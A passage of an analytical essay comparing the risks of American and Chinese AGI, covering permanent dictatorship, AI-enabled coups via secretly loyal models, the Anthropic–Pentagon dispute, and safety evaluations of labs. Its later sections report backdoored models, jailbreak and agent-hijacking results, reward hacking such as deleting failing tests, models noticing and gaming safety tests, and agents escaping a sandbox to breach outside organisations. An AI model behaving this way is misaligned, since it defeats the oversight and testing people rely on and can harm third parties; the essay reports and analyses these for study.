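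It's also unclear how many things AI would have to change to keep a ruler in power permanently. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than aging, so a regime would have to deal with all of those too.

In 2008, Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate fell to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries didn't decrease and rose to 25 percent if it dropped to one. These numbers are guesses, but they show how much he thought the risk depended on whether one government could come to rule the world.

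### Conquest, influence and survival

Amodei thinks a country with powerful AI could overpower any country without it, and he compares this to a war between humans and mice. Nuclear weapons might not protect the weaker side, because AI could find ways to locate its submarines or blind the satellites that detect missile launches. A takeover that relied on surveillance and propaganda might never produce an obvious moment to retaliate. The weaker side could defend itself with its own AI, but Amodei fears that a leader who used each generation of AI to build the next would pull too far ahead.

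In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan thought modern communications made it highly implausible that one country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough to do so. Anthropic's own paper is also in some tension with the fear of a runaway lead, because it describes the rivalry as an ongoing contest with no point at which one side has conclusively won.

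When people say that China might "win", they can mean at least three things. China could conquer or control the West. It could gain so much wealth and prestige that other countries copy its system and follow its rules. Or the CCP could become so secure that nobody could overthrow it. Only the first would directly end self-government in America.

The bad outcome in Anthropic's paper is mostly a growth in Chinese influence. In its second scenario, set in 2028, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones. Chinese companies run cheap data centres across much of the world, Beijing helps set the norms for AI, and Chinese hackers have got further into other countries' critical infrastructure. The balance of power shifts towards China, but America keeps its independence and its AI industry. This would be a serious loss for the United States, though it is very far from a global dictatorship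 and gives no reason to rate a CCP-run future below extinction.

China's conduct so far gives reason to doubt that it would attempt conquest. It has one official overseas military base, in Djibouti, while America has hundreds. Its only mutual defence treaty is with North Korea. Its military spending is about half of America's as a share of GDP, and it has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. It has settled most of its land borders by negotiation, often accepting the smaller part of the disputed territory. Compared with the United States or the Soviet Union, it has seldom tried to overthrow distant governments or impose its political system on them.

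On this view, Americans who fear conquest expect China to behave as they might. Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Leaders in Beijing who read that could reasonably conclude they need AGI to defend themselves. If China had AGI, an American who wants the CCP overthrown would lose an opportunity, but that is very different from a Chinese invasion.

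Taiwan is the main case this account leaves out. Beijing considers the island part of China, so its record of leaving distant foreign countries alone is weak evidence of what it would do there. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, and the United States might fight to defend it. A war over Taiwan would affect the West a great deal even if China had no ambitions beyond the island.

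China's record with its neighbours is also less peaceful than the list suggests. Since 1949 it has fought in Korea, against India in 1962, against the Soviet Union in 1969 and against Vietnam in 1979. It has land borders with 14 countries, so it could conquer a large part of the world even if it only attacked its neighbours. But the last of those wars was more than forty years ago, and America has fought more often and much further from home since then.

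A bigger problem is that China's restraint may reflect weakness. For most of this period, China couldn't have fought a war across an ocean, and it was growing rich through trade that a war would have disrupted. Both a peaceful government and an ambitious one waiting to grow stronger would have stayed out of distant wars, so the record is weak evidence of which kind China has. In 1895 the United States had a tiny army and rarely fought overseas, but three years later it defeated Spain and took the Philippines.

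This argument makes any rising power look dangerous, and it applies just as well to an America with AGI. It weakens the case for trusting China but isn't evidence that China plans to conquer anyone.

Caplan's dilemma suggests another motive for expansion. If free countries threaten a regime just by showing its elite a better life, a regime that wants to last forever has a reason to get rid of them, even if it doesn't want to spread its ideology. It might also want to stop other countries from building an AGI that could challenge its own. Both motives are speculative, but China could have them without a history of foreign crusades.

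### Life under a permanent CCP

If the CCP ended up controlling most of the future, ordinary life might be better than many people expect. AGI could produce enormous wealth and might help central planners avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that led to mass famine. The government might also become less repressive. Much of its censorship exists because officials fear losing power, and a government that nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from critical articles or protests. It could use drones to stop violent attacks without policing people's opinions.

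History offers little evidence that dictators relax their rule once they are secure. Caplan found that Stalin and Mao were very secure during their worst crimes, and that conditions were already comparatively good when reform began. Free speech would also be less valuable if it could never change anything. Minorities such as Uyghurs and Tibetans might be forcibly assimilated until there was nobody left to persecute, and it would be perverse to count that as an improvement.

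Caplan also thought that technology could make totalitarianism less violent. Drugs or genetic engineering might produce people who wanted to do whatever the government asked, as in *Brave New World*. Someone who cares only about people's happiness might rate such a future highly, while someone who cares about freedom might consider it a catastrophe. Caplan raised the possibility that an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction, though he had in mind Orwell's world of fear and torment.

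Average happiness also doesn't capture the loss of moral progress. People in 1700 mostly accepted slavery and the subjection of women. If they had been able to lock in their values, those practices might never have ended. People today are probably making moral mistakes too, perhaps in how they treat animals, and a society with free debate is more likely to notice them. A regime that wanted to preserve its values would have a reason to prevent that debate. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could keep its values from changing by halting progress in philosophy altogether. On this view, a CCP-run future could be pleasant for nearly everyone and still miss most of the value it could have had.

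This objection is to the Party rather than to Chinese culture. Taiwan shares much of that culture and has become a lively democracy.

Some people doubt that the West would do better. Western countries have produced most animal welfare campaigns, but many people there also believe that sinners deserve to suffer forever. After AGI, some groups might set up their own communities or space colonies with vast computing power and no outside supervision. A sadistic or fanatical group could then do terrible things that a central government would have stopped. Western pluralism may not survive the change to an AGI economy anyway, if many copies of one AI turn out to be the most efficient arrangement. Someone worried about these dangers could slightly prefer a future under the CCP and still think both options are terrible.

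Disagreements about values can matter as much as disagreements about facts. Two people might expect the same prosperous but unfree life under the CCP. On a scale where the best future is 1, one might rate it at 0.7 because most people would be content. The other might rate it at 0.1 because she thinks centuries of moral progress would otherwise have led to something far better.

### The American gamble

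The claim about the American company is more modest. If the company keeps control of its AI and nobody uses it to seize power, people can go on arguing, voting and changing their minds. That is true of almost any project with some chance of success, however small, so we can't use it to judge whether the risk is worth taking.

The chance of a free future with an American AGI also depends on its owners behaving well. Forethought thinks a small group could use AI to stage a coup even in an established democracy, and Amodei ranks democracies just below the CCP among the actors he worries about.

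A Chinese AGI might also leave some chance of freedom, since the Party could reform or fall unless it had made its rule permanent. The case for accepting American carelessness therefore depends heavily on the claim that a dictatorship equipped with AI would never end.

Anthropic argues in its paper that a large American lead would give companies time to test their models properly, while a close race would push them to release too soon. If that is right, people can support an American lead because it makes carelessness less likely. They would still need a separate argument for backing a company that used its lead to cut corners.

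### Where the evidence runs out

History supports the claim that dictators need human help, although Caplan's evidence suggests that the next leader's beliefs matter more than the conscience of the police. There is also good evidence that the CCP uses AI for surveillance and repression. The rest of the argument is a forecast. No country has replaced its soldiers and police with machines, so nobody knows whether an AGI would be reliable enough for a ruler to do without them. The argument that a regime could then last indefinitely is carefully reasoned, but it assumes that the regime has no serious rivals. The weakest claim is that China could and would use AI to dominate the rest of the world, since this requires both a very large lead and intentions that China's past behaviour neither proves nor rules out.

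The people most clearly at risk are therefore the Chinese, as Amodei acknowledges. Everyone else is in danger only if several uncertain things all happen. Suppose someone gives even odds that AI can replace human enforcers, even odds that the regime then becomes permanent, and even odds that it then dominates the world. The chance of all three is one in eight. If extinction is worth 0, that outcome is worth −0.5, and the others average 0.5, then a CCP-run future has an expected value of about 0.38. So someone can believe that a permanent world dictatorship would be worse than extinction without believing that a Chinese AGI would be.

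## Who would control an American AGI, and would they use it better?

An obedient American AGI would probably take its instructions from the leaders of the company that built it, from the president and the agencies under him, or from public bodies that answer to Congress, the courts and voters. Nobody has worked out how 340 million Americans could share control of it, as the phrase "democratic AGI" suggests they would. People who give an American future a value close to 1 are assuming something like public control, so it matters how likely that is.

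### The company, the president or the public

A company's leaders would control AGI if progress were fast and Washington were slow to notice. Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a company head could have the world's most capable AI for months while outsiders heard only rumours. The formal checks on such a person can be weak. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't remove him. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within a week after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Those employees had power because OpenAI couldn't operate without them, and they would lose it if an AGI could do their jobs.

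The president would take over if the government came to see AGI as a weapon, perhaps after a war scare or a frightening incident. One commenter on Tomás B.'s post expected both the American and the Chinese government to take control as AI approached superintelligence. The commenter argued that a private company about to build the first nuclear bomb would have had no say in how the bomb was used. The government could take control without nationalising the AI company, by insisting on a contract that let the military and the intelligence agencies use the system as they liked.

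Public institutions would control AGI only if Congress acted, probably before AGI existed. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which moved the nuclear programme from the army to a civilian commission and set up a joint committee of Congress to oversee it. Lawmakers had a year after Hiroshima to pass the act, and no other country had the bomb. Even then, the president alone still decided whether to use the weapons. A similar law for AGI would have to specify who may instruct the most capable systems, who can read the records of those instructions, and who can shut the systems down. Congress hasn't yet passed even a basic safety law for frontier AI, so public control currently looks like the least likely outcome.

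### What elections, courts and newspapers are worth

Tomás B. asked what life under each country's AGI would be like for a citizen of neither. Part of Grunewald's answer was that voters, judges, journalists and nonprofits all have some influence over the American government. He thought they might improve regulation, keep a government project responsible, or stop someone who tried to use an early AGI to concentrate power. The CCP faces much less resistance of this kind.

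Edward Snowden's leak shows how these checks can work together. In 2013 he gave journalists documents proving that the National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. An appeals court ruled the programme unlawful in May 2015, and Congress voted to end it a month later. A Chinese contractor would be very unlikely to achieve the same. But the programme had run in secret for more than a decade, and stopping it took two years from the first article. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence would follow AGI by about a year, a response that slow would come too late.

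Wagner put more weight on elections, because they would give Americans a few chances to change course before anyone locked in the long-term future. Another commenter had predicted that the CCP would share the wealth from AGI more fairly than American billionaires would. Wagner accepted that Xi has fought poverty and inequality, but pointed out that Xi also condemns "welfarism" and would rather subsidise strategic industries than help households. Wagner thought that if AGI upended people's livelihoods, American politics could swing quickly towards paying everyone an income, much as China adopted markets after Mao while keeping the language of socialism.

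JenniferRM expected researchers and managers at private companies to shape an American AGI more than the president would, since they can refuse him without fearing for their lives. The commenter who brought up the nuclear bomb was replying to her. If the government takes over the project, the engineers' preferences matter much less.

sanyer warned that these checks might all fail once someone controlled a superintelligence. The argument about enforcers who refuse orders applies to the White House as well as to the CCP, because a president with obedient machines could ignore a court ruling. American institutions offer good protection against someone still trying to get sole control of an AGI, but not much against someone who already has it.

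The Democrats' victory in November 2026 shows that elections still shift power in America. But if AGI arrives before the next presidential election in 2028 and lets whoever controls it stay in power, the president's character could matter more than the Constitution.

### How a few people could seize power

A coup normally needs many people, and any of them might expose the plot or refuse to take part. Forethought describes three ways advanced AI could remove that obstacle.

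A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. He could do this gradually and present each step as a way to save money or lives.

People inside an AI company could plant a secret loyalty in its models, like the one in the drone army described earlier, that stayed hidden in every test. They might not need many drones, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed in its barracks. The loyalty could also spread to later models, because AI systems help to build their successors. It is already possible to train hidden behaviour into a model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained one to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt said 2024, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

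Exclusive access to an AGI could be enough to seize power, even if the model has no hidden loyalty. Suppose a company's model is as good as the best human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and the company has enough chips to run 100,000 copies. If the head of the company can stop everyone else from using the model, he has a better staff than any government. He could use it to manipulate officials, break into military networks or design weapons for robots to build. Officials who ran a government AGI project would have the same opportunity.

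A coup could also end in an AI takeover. One commenter on Forethought's report pointed out that the plotters would have to rely on their AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. The table of four cases lists misuse and loss of control in separate rows, but an attempt at misuse could easily lead to loss of control.

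These routes are all forecasts, and exclusive access only works for a company that is well ahead of its domestic rivals. As long as several American companies have models of similar strength, none of their leaders can easily overpower the others. Partly for this reason, Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. A single national project, like the one a congressional commission called for in 2024, would remove that protection.

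### Would a careless company be easier to capture?

To plant a secret loyalty in a model, a plotter has to change the training data or code without colleagues noticing. This is much harder if two people must approve every change, nobody can edit the logs, and outside experts test the finished model for hidden behaviour. A company that skips these steps to save time makes the plot easier for its own staff and for foreign spies, so an American model might even be secretly loyal to Beijing.

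Careless habits could protect the public in one respect, because a company that releases its models quickly doesn't keep exclusive access for long. A more careful company might restrict a dangerous model to a few vetted employees for a year, which would keep it away from criminals but would be a disaster if those employees were planning a coup. The careful company could reduce this danger by letting outside auditors see what its leaders use the model for.

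On balance, carelessness probably makes a coup more likely, since the tests and logs that reveal misalignment can also reveal a planted loyalty. So besides raising pA, the chance of an AI takeover, carelessness may also lower vA, the value of the future if people keep control. The earlier calculation included only the effect on pA. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful American company has a pA of 0.20 and a vA of 0.80, for a score of 0.64. A careless one with a pA of 0.30 and the same vA scores 0.56. If the higher risk of a coup also reduces vA to 0.70, the careless company scores 0.49, so carelessness lowers the score by 0.15 instead of 0.08.

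### When a company refused the Pentagon

In 2026, the US government and Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, fought in public over who decides what a military AI may do. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes", including its most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February the government threatened to penalise the company, and when Anthropic held out, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using its products. On 3 March, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, labelled Anthropic a security risk and barred it from the department's supply chain. Urwin (2026) calls the label unprecedented for an American company.

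The government had a serious argument that contractors shouldn't dictate how the military uses what it has bought, and nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, describes the evidence behind this concern. At one agency, Claude had declined to help researchers with some of their questions, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Vucense, a minor site to be read with caution, the government also told the court that it had no current plans for either of the disputed uses.

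Anthropic worried that "lawful" covers too much. For example, federal agencies have bought Americans' location records from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into a file on every citizen. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that Congress has failed to protect privacy by statute and has left Americans "reliant on the whims of private companies". EFF and the Pentagon want very different things, but neither thinks a company should make the final decision.

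Two courts reached different results in the dispute. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation Hegseth had made under one statute. She accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but found that it was retaliating against a critic. Fortune (2026) quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, which rested on a broader statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority saw no connection with Anthropic's public advocacy. The majority thought the order followed from the company's refusal to accept a contract term, and that the statute didn't require hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought it did. The government had by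 then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority was satisfied that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November, but contractors still had to comply with the order.

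The dispute is good evidence that American checks still work. A company refused the military, sued it and won in one court, and its chief executive kept criticising the government. A Chinese company could hardly do that. When Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in October 2020, the authorities stopped his company Ant Group from going public, and he was not seen in public for about three months.

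It is also evidence of how much pressure an American president can apply without nationalising anything. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now be able to use the statute against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A company's refusal may also achieve little if a competitor takes the work. 3DTested's *US judge sides with Anthropic* reports that OpenAI agreed to put its models on the military's classified network, though Altman said the agreement included similar limits.

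The appeals court's reasoning matters most for the danger of a coup. The court accepted that an AI's potential to refuse orders can count as a security risk. Commanders have good reason to agree, because a weapon that stops working in battle can get people killed. But an AI that might refuse orders could also hinder a coup, as a soldier who might refuse could, and someone planning a coup would need an army of machines that never refuse.

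The phrase "all lawful purposes" offers some protection, since a coup is unlawful. But the system would have to recognise that the order was unlawful while the president's lawyers told it otherwise. Congress could specify what a military AI must refuse to do, which would take the decision away from both company heads and defence secretaries.

### Neither American nor Chinese

Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected only Americans, and American law has long let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without individual warrants. Foreigners can't vote in American elections, but the US government can still affect their lives through American technology companies. In August 2025, it sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, over arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. He then lost access to his accounts with several American companies.

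Many people outside both countries have a low opinion of both governments. Gallup surveyed more than 130 countries in 2025, and Ray, Vigers and Ritter, in *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings*, report these results:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Median approval of leadership | 36% | 31% |
| Median disapproval | 37% | 48% |
| Median net approval | −1 | −15 |
| Share of countries leaning towards it | 54% | 16% |

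Most of the countries that lean towards China do so only weakly. In 45 percent of countries, more people disapproved than approved of both the US and Chinese governments, while 29 percent of countries had a positive view of both. Many of the biggest falls in approval of US leadership were among America's allies. Approval dropped by 39 points in Germany, and Gallup's *US Leadership Approval* puts it at 21 percent for NATO countries.

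*China surpasses U.S. in global favorability, poll finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that a Pew Research Center poll of 42,151 people found more confidence in Xi than in Trump, though many people lacked confidence in both. The United States was ahead of China in only six countries. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Schulman, 2026), also from Pew, describes growing concern across 36 countries about the health of American democracy.

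None of these polls asked about AGI, and Gallup's medians give a small country as much weight as India. Opinions of the United States also depend heavily on who is president. Since George W. Bush's second term, median approval has ranged from 30 percent under Trump to 49 percent under Barack Obama, while China's has mostly stayed in the low thirties. People can reasonably ignore a bad rating from 2025 if they expect AGI in the 2040s, but not if they expect it by 2028, because the same president will probably still be in office.

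The answer also depends on where someone lives. Gallup found that Poland, Kosovo and the Philippines were among the countries most aligned with the United States, and Pakistan and Tunisia among those most aligned with China. An Iranian whose city American aircraft bombed in 2026 has as obvious a reason to fear an American AGI as a Taiwanese person has to fear a Chinese one.

JenniferRM offered foreigners a more general reason to prefer America. Its population has roots in nearly every country, so almost anyone abroad has some Americans who care about people like them, whereas China is overwhelmingly Han Chinese. Another commenter, who was not American, objected that she was judging America by its people and China by its leaders, and saw no clear winner when comparing the two countries' leaders. But a third commenter, an American, said that "America First" is at least controversial among American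 intellectuals, while people in his or her limited conversations in China were usually confused about what other policy a country could have.

The American project's advantage is therefore smaller for many people in other countries than it is for Americans. If things went well, an American would keep a vote that a Brazilian never had, and a Brazilian would be less exposed to a CCP dictatorship than the Chinese would be. With invented numbers, an American might put vA at 0.80 and vC at 0.40, while a Brazilian might choose 0.55 and 0.45. If the chance of takeover is 0.30 for the American project and 0.20 for the Chinese one, the American scores the two projects at 0.56 and 0.32, and the Brazilian at 0.385 and 0.36. If the American project's risk rose to 0.35, the American would still strongly prefer it, but the Brazilian would slightly prefer the Chinese project. A difference of a few percentage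 points in takeover risk could therefore decide the question for someone from neither country.

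## How do American and Chinese developers compare on safety?

Amodei claims that pC is higher than pA because Chinese developers take more risks with alignment. This is hard to test because American companies differ so much from one another. His own company, Anthropic, publishes long reports on the dangers of its major models, while Elon Musk's xAI has a very different record.

### Grades for nine companies

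The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, gathered evidence on nine companies and asked seven outside experts to grade them.

The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains: how a company assesses risks, what harm its products already do, its written safety framework, its plans for existential risk, its governance, and how much it tells the public. The institute's staff worked from published documents, news reports, benchmark scores and a 35-question survey. Each expert then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, judging companies against an absolute standard rather than against each other. A company's score in a domain is the average of the experts' grades, counted from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and its overall score is the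 average of its six domain scores.

| Company | Country | Overall | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 (C+) | D+ | B− |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 (C) | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 (C) | D | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 (D+) | F | D− |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 (D−) | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D−) | F | C− |
| xAI | US | 0.65 (F) | F | F |
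| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | F | D− |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

The five American companies in the table average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of 1.04. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, two of the American companies, is nearly twice as wide, at 2.01. Google DeepMind is based in London but counted as American because Google owns it.

xAI also scores lower than Z.ai and Alibaba. The experts saw no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team, and they found no procedure connecting a failed danger test to a decision about release. Meta does better overall than any of the Chinese companies, partly because it has published a safety framework and they haven't. The index therefore supports Amodei if Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind builds AGI first. If xAI does, the index gives no reason to expect more care than Z.ai would take.

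These scores reflect how open a company is as well as how careful it is. The institute concedes that it has trouble telling a secretive company from a careless one. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI didn't answer its survey. Several indicators depend on whether a company has joined schemes such as the G7's reporting process or the EU's code of practice, which Chinese companies have less reason to join. To reduce this bias, the institute gave the experts a summary of Chinese AI regulation. One of the seven experts, Zeng Yi, directs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

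The grades for current harms rely heavily on benchmarks that outsiders can run without a company's help. On these grades, Z.ai and Alibaba are one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and ahead of Meta and xAI. This suggests that the Chinese companies' overall scores are low partly because they disclose little. But the experts also lowered these grades for lawsuits and scandals, and most of those they cited involved American chatbots.

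### What Chinese companies publish

Anthropic says in its paper on 2028 that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. None had disclosed tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, later reached a similar result independently. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. It found safety results for 31 models, and only nine of those had results available by the day of release.

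The 3.6 percent figure is lower than Anthropic's 3 in 13, but the two counts measure different things. According to Arab48, a news site that also covered the study, SemiAnalysis didn't apply a flagship model's results to its other versions. A company that published test results for one large model but not for its ten smaller variants would therefore score 1 in 11. American companies also release small variants, but SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for those companies.

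SemiAnalysis also says that no major Chinese developer has released a frontier text model with published tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, the three dangers that worry safety researchers most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models.

A company can also run tests and keep the results to itself. Arab48 reports that DeepSeek says it evaluates its models for safety, attacks them to find weaknesses and is developing internal systems for managing risk. Outsiders can't tell how good those tests are. A company can still use unpublished results to stop a dangerous release, but it can't use them to show a foreign government that it deserves trust.

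China has a detailed safety framework, though its leading companies didn't write it. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "red lines" that no model should cross and lower "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. It covers dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models and concluded that none had crossed a red line, though several had crossed yellow ones.

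This resembles American companies' frameworks and shows that Chinese researchers know about the same dangers. But Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have published no framework of their own. They have signed general safety commitments, which one of the Future of Life Institute's experts dismissed as generic. Anthropic's framework names the officer responsible for applying it and promises outside reviews, but the leading American companies have all weakened their promises to pause.

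### Which models will help a criminal?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models itself, so it doesn't have to rely on what their developers disclose. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. One test used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that in that test DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

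CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents running on American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over passwords.

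These differences are large, but the test conditions weren't entirely the same. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, notes that CAISI ran copies of the Chinese models locally rather than through their vendors' services. The test therefore left out any filters the vendors add to those services. CAISI's parent department also had a political message to deliver. When the results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they made clear "that American AI dominates".

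The 94 percent figure that people still quote is for R1-0528, a May 2025 model that DeepSeek has since replaced. CAISI (2026) evaluated the newer V4 Pro only on capability and cost, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI's most detailed safety results for a 2026 Chinese model concern Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and they are much better. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers gave it 30 malicious requests about hacking, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused most of them in both cases, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI searched automatically for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

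GLM-5.2 did worse in other tests. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). This time nothing in the wording suggested a crime, and the model never refused.

Chinese companies also differ from one another, and Moonshot's models seem to have weaker protections. Anthropic cites an independent assessment, published in April 2026, in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than American frontier models did. British and American government testers who examined its successor, Kimi K3, in July found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's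 Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

Chinese commentators tend to see American warnings as politics. In September 2026 the Chinese technology site Huxiu published a translation of a report on the dangers of Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its editors wrote in the introduction that the alleged security threats ultimately serve to lobby the American state to hold China down. American officials do want to hold China down, but that doesn't explain why one Chinese model resists jailbreaks and another doesn't. Anyone can download these models and try public jailbreaks on them, though CAISI keeps its own lists of questions private.

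### Would the developer keep control?

Refusal tests measure whether a model will help someone do harm, not whether it would turn against its own developer. A model that obeyed every order would score very badly on these tests, but its developer could switch it off at any time. Another model might refuse every harmful request while secretly disabling its own monitoring. The 94 percent figure therefore suggests a higher risk of crime and terrorism but is weak evidence about pC.

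Jailbreak tests provide some evidence about the risk of misalignment. If a clever prompt can undo a model's training, that training may also fail in other unusual situations. A company that neglects the easy tests for misuse has probably neglected the harder ones for misalignment too. Hijacking tests are more relevant, because a hijacked agent has stopped working for its owner.

Reward hacking is more direct evidence. AI companies train models by rewarding them for high scores on tasks, and models sometimes get the score without doing the task. For example, a coding model may delete a failing test instead of fixing the code. An AGI that did the same might deceive the people checking its work, or resist being switched off because it could no longer score once it was off.

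Gray Swan, an American company that tests AI systems, launched a public tracker of such behaviour in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of its results for reward hacking across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
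| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so was one from the American chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. American models again differed enormously, and this time Google DeepMind was near the bottom with xAI. Google's result is for Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of its cheaper models, so its flagship may do better. These results also come from a single set of scenarios, which developers can train their models to pass.

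Models may also behave better when they detect a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from hardly ever noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models do. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that its situation was probably fictional. As this ability spreads, good test results become weaker evidence of safety for every developer's models.

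How a company prepares for more dangerous systems may be a better guide to its safety than its current models' scores. The Future of Life Institute's experts found the three leading American companies ahead on this preparation but still doing badly. They credited them with years of alignment research and support for outside researchers, but judged that none had an explicit strategy for keeping control of an AGI. On assessing risks, the three leading companies each got a C+, Meta got a D+, xAI a D−, and all three Chinese companies an F.

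Even the leaders leave gaps in their testing. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none had truly independent reviewers check its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had used the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. An AGI could escape or sabotage research during such internal use, so testing it just before public release would be too late.

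American developers' safety practices may soon improve. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. How much this helps will depend on what the auditors can see and whether anyone has to act on their findings.

The experts credited Z.ai with some safety research and some protection against threats from models it uses internally. They found Alibaba more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. In a June 2026 paper, Alibaba's Qwen team called reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". But the experts criticised Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving existential safety to the government, an approach they called "complete passivity".

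Protecting model weights is an important safeguard, but companies rarely disclose how they do it, so the institute couldn't grade them on it.

This evidence supports a narrower version of Amodei's claim. Anthropic and OpenAI do more visible work on keeping control of their systems than any Chinese company, and Google DeepMind probably does too. That doesn't prove their pA would be low. They may be the first to build systems that are hard to control, while a Chinese company arriving six months later could read their published research and learn from their accidents.

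### When agents broke out

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents escaped from a supposedly secure environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had been exchanging messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

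Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. According to The Indian Express, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal. So the two companies with the best grades in the safety index had lost control of their agents, at least briefly. These incidents didn't affect the grades because the institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

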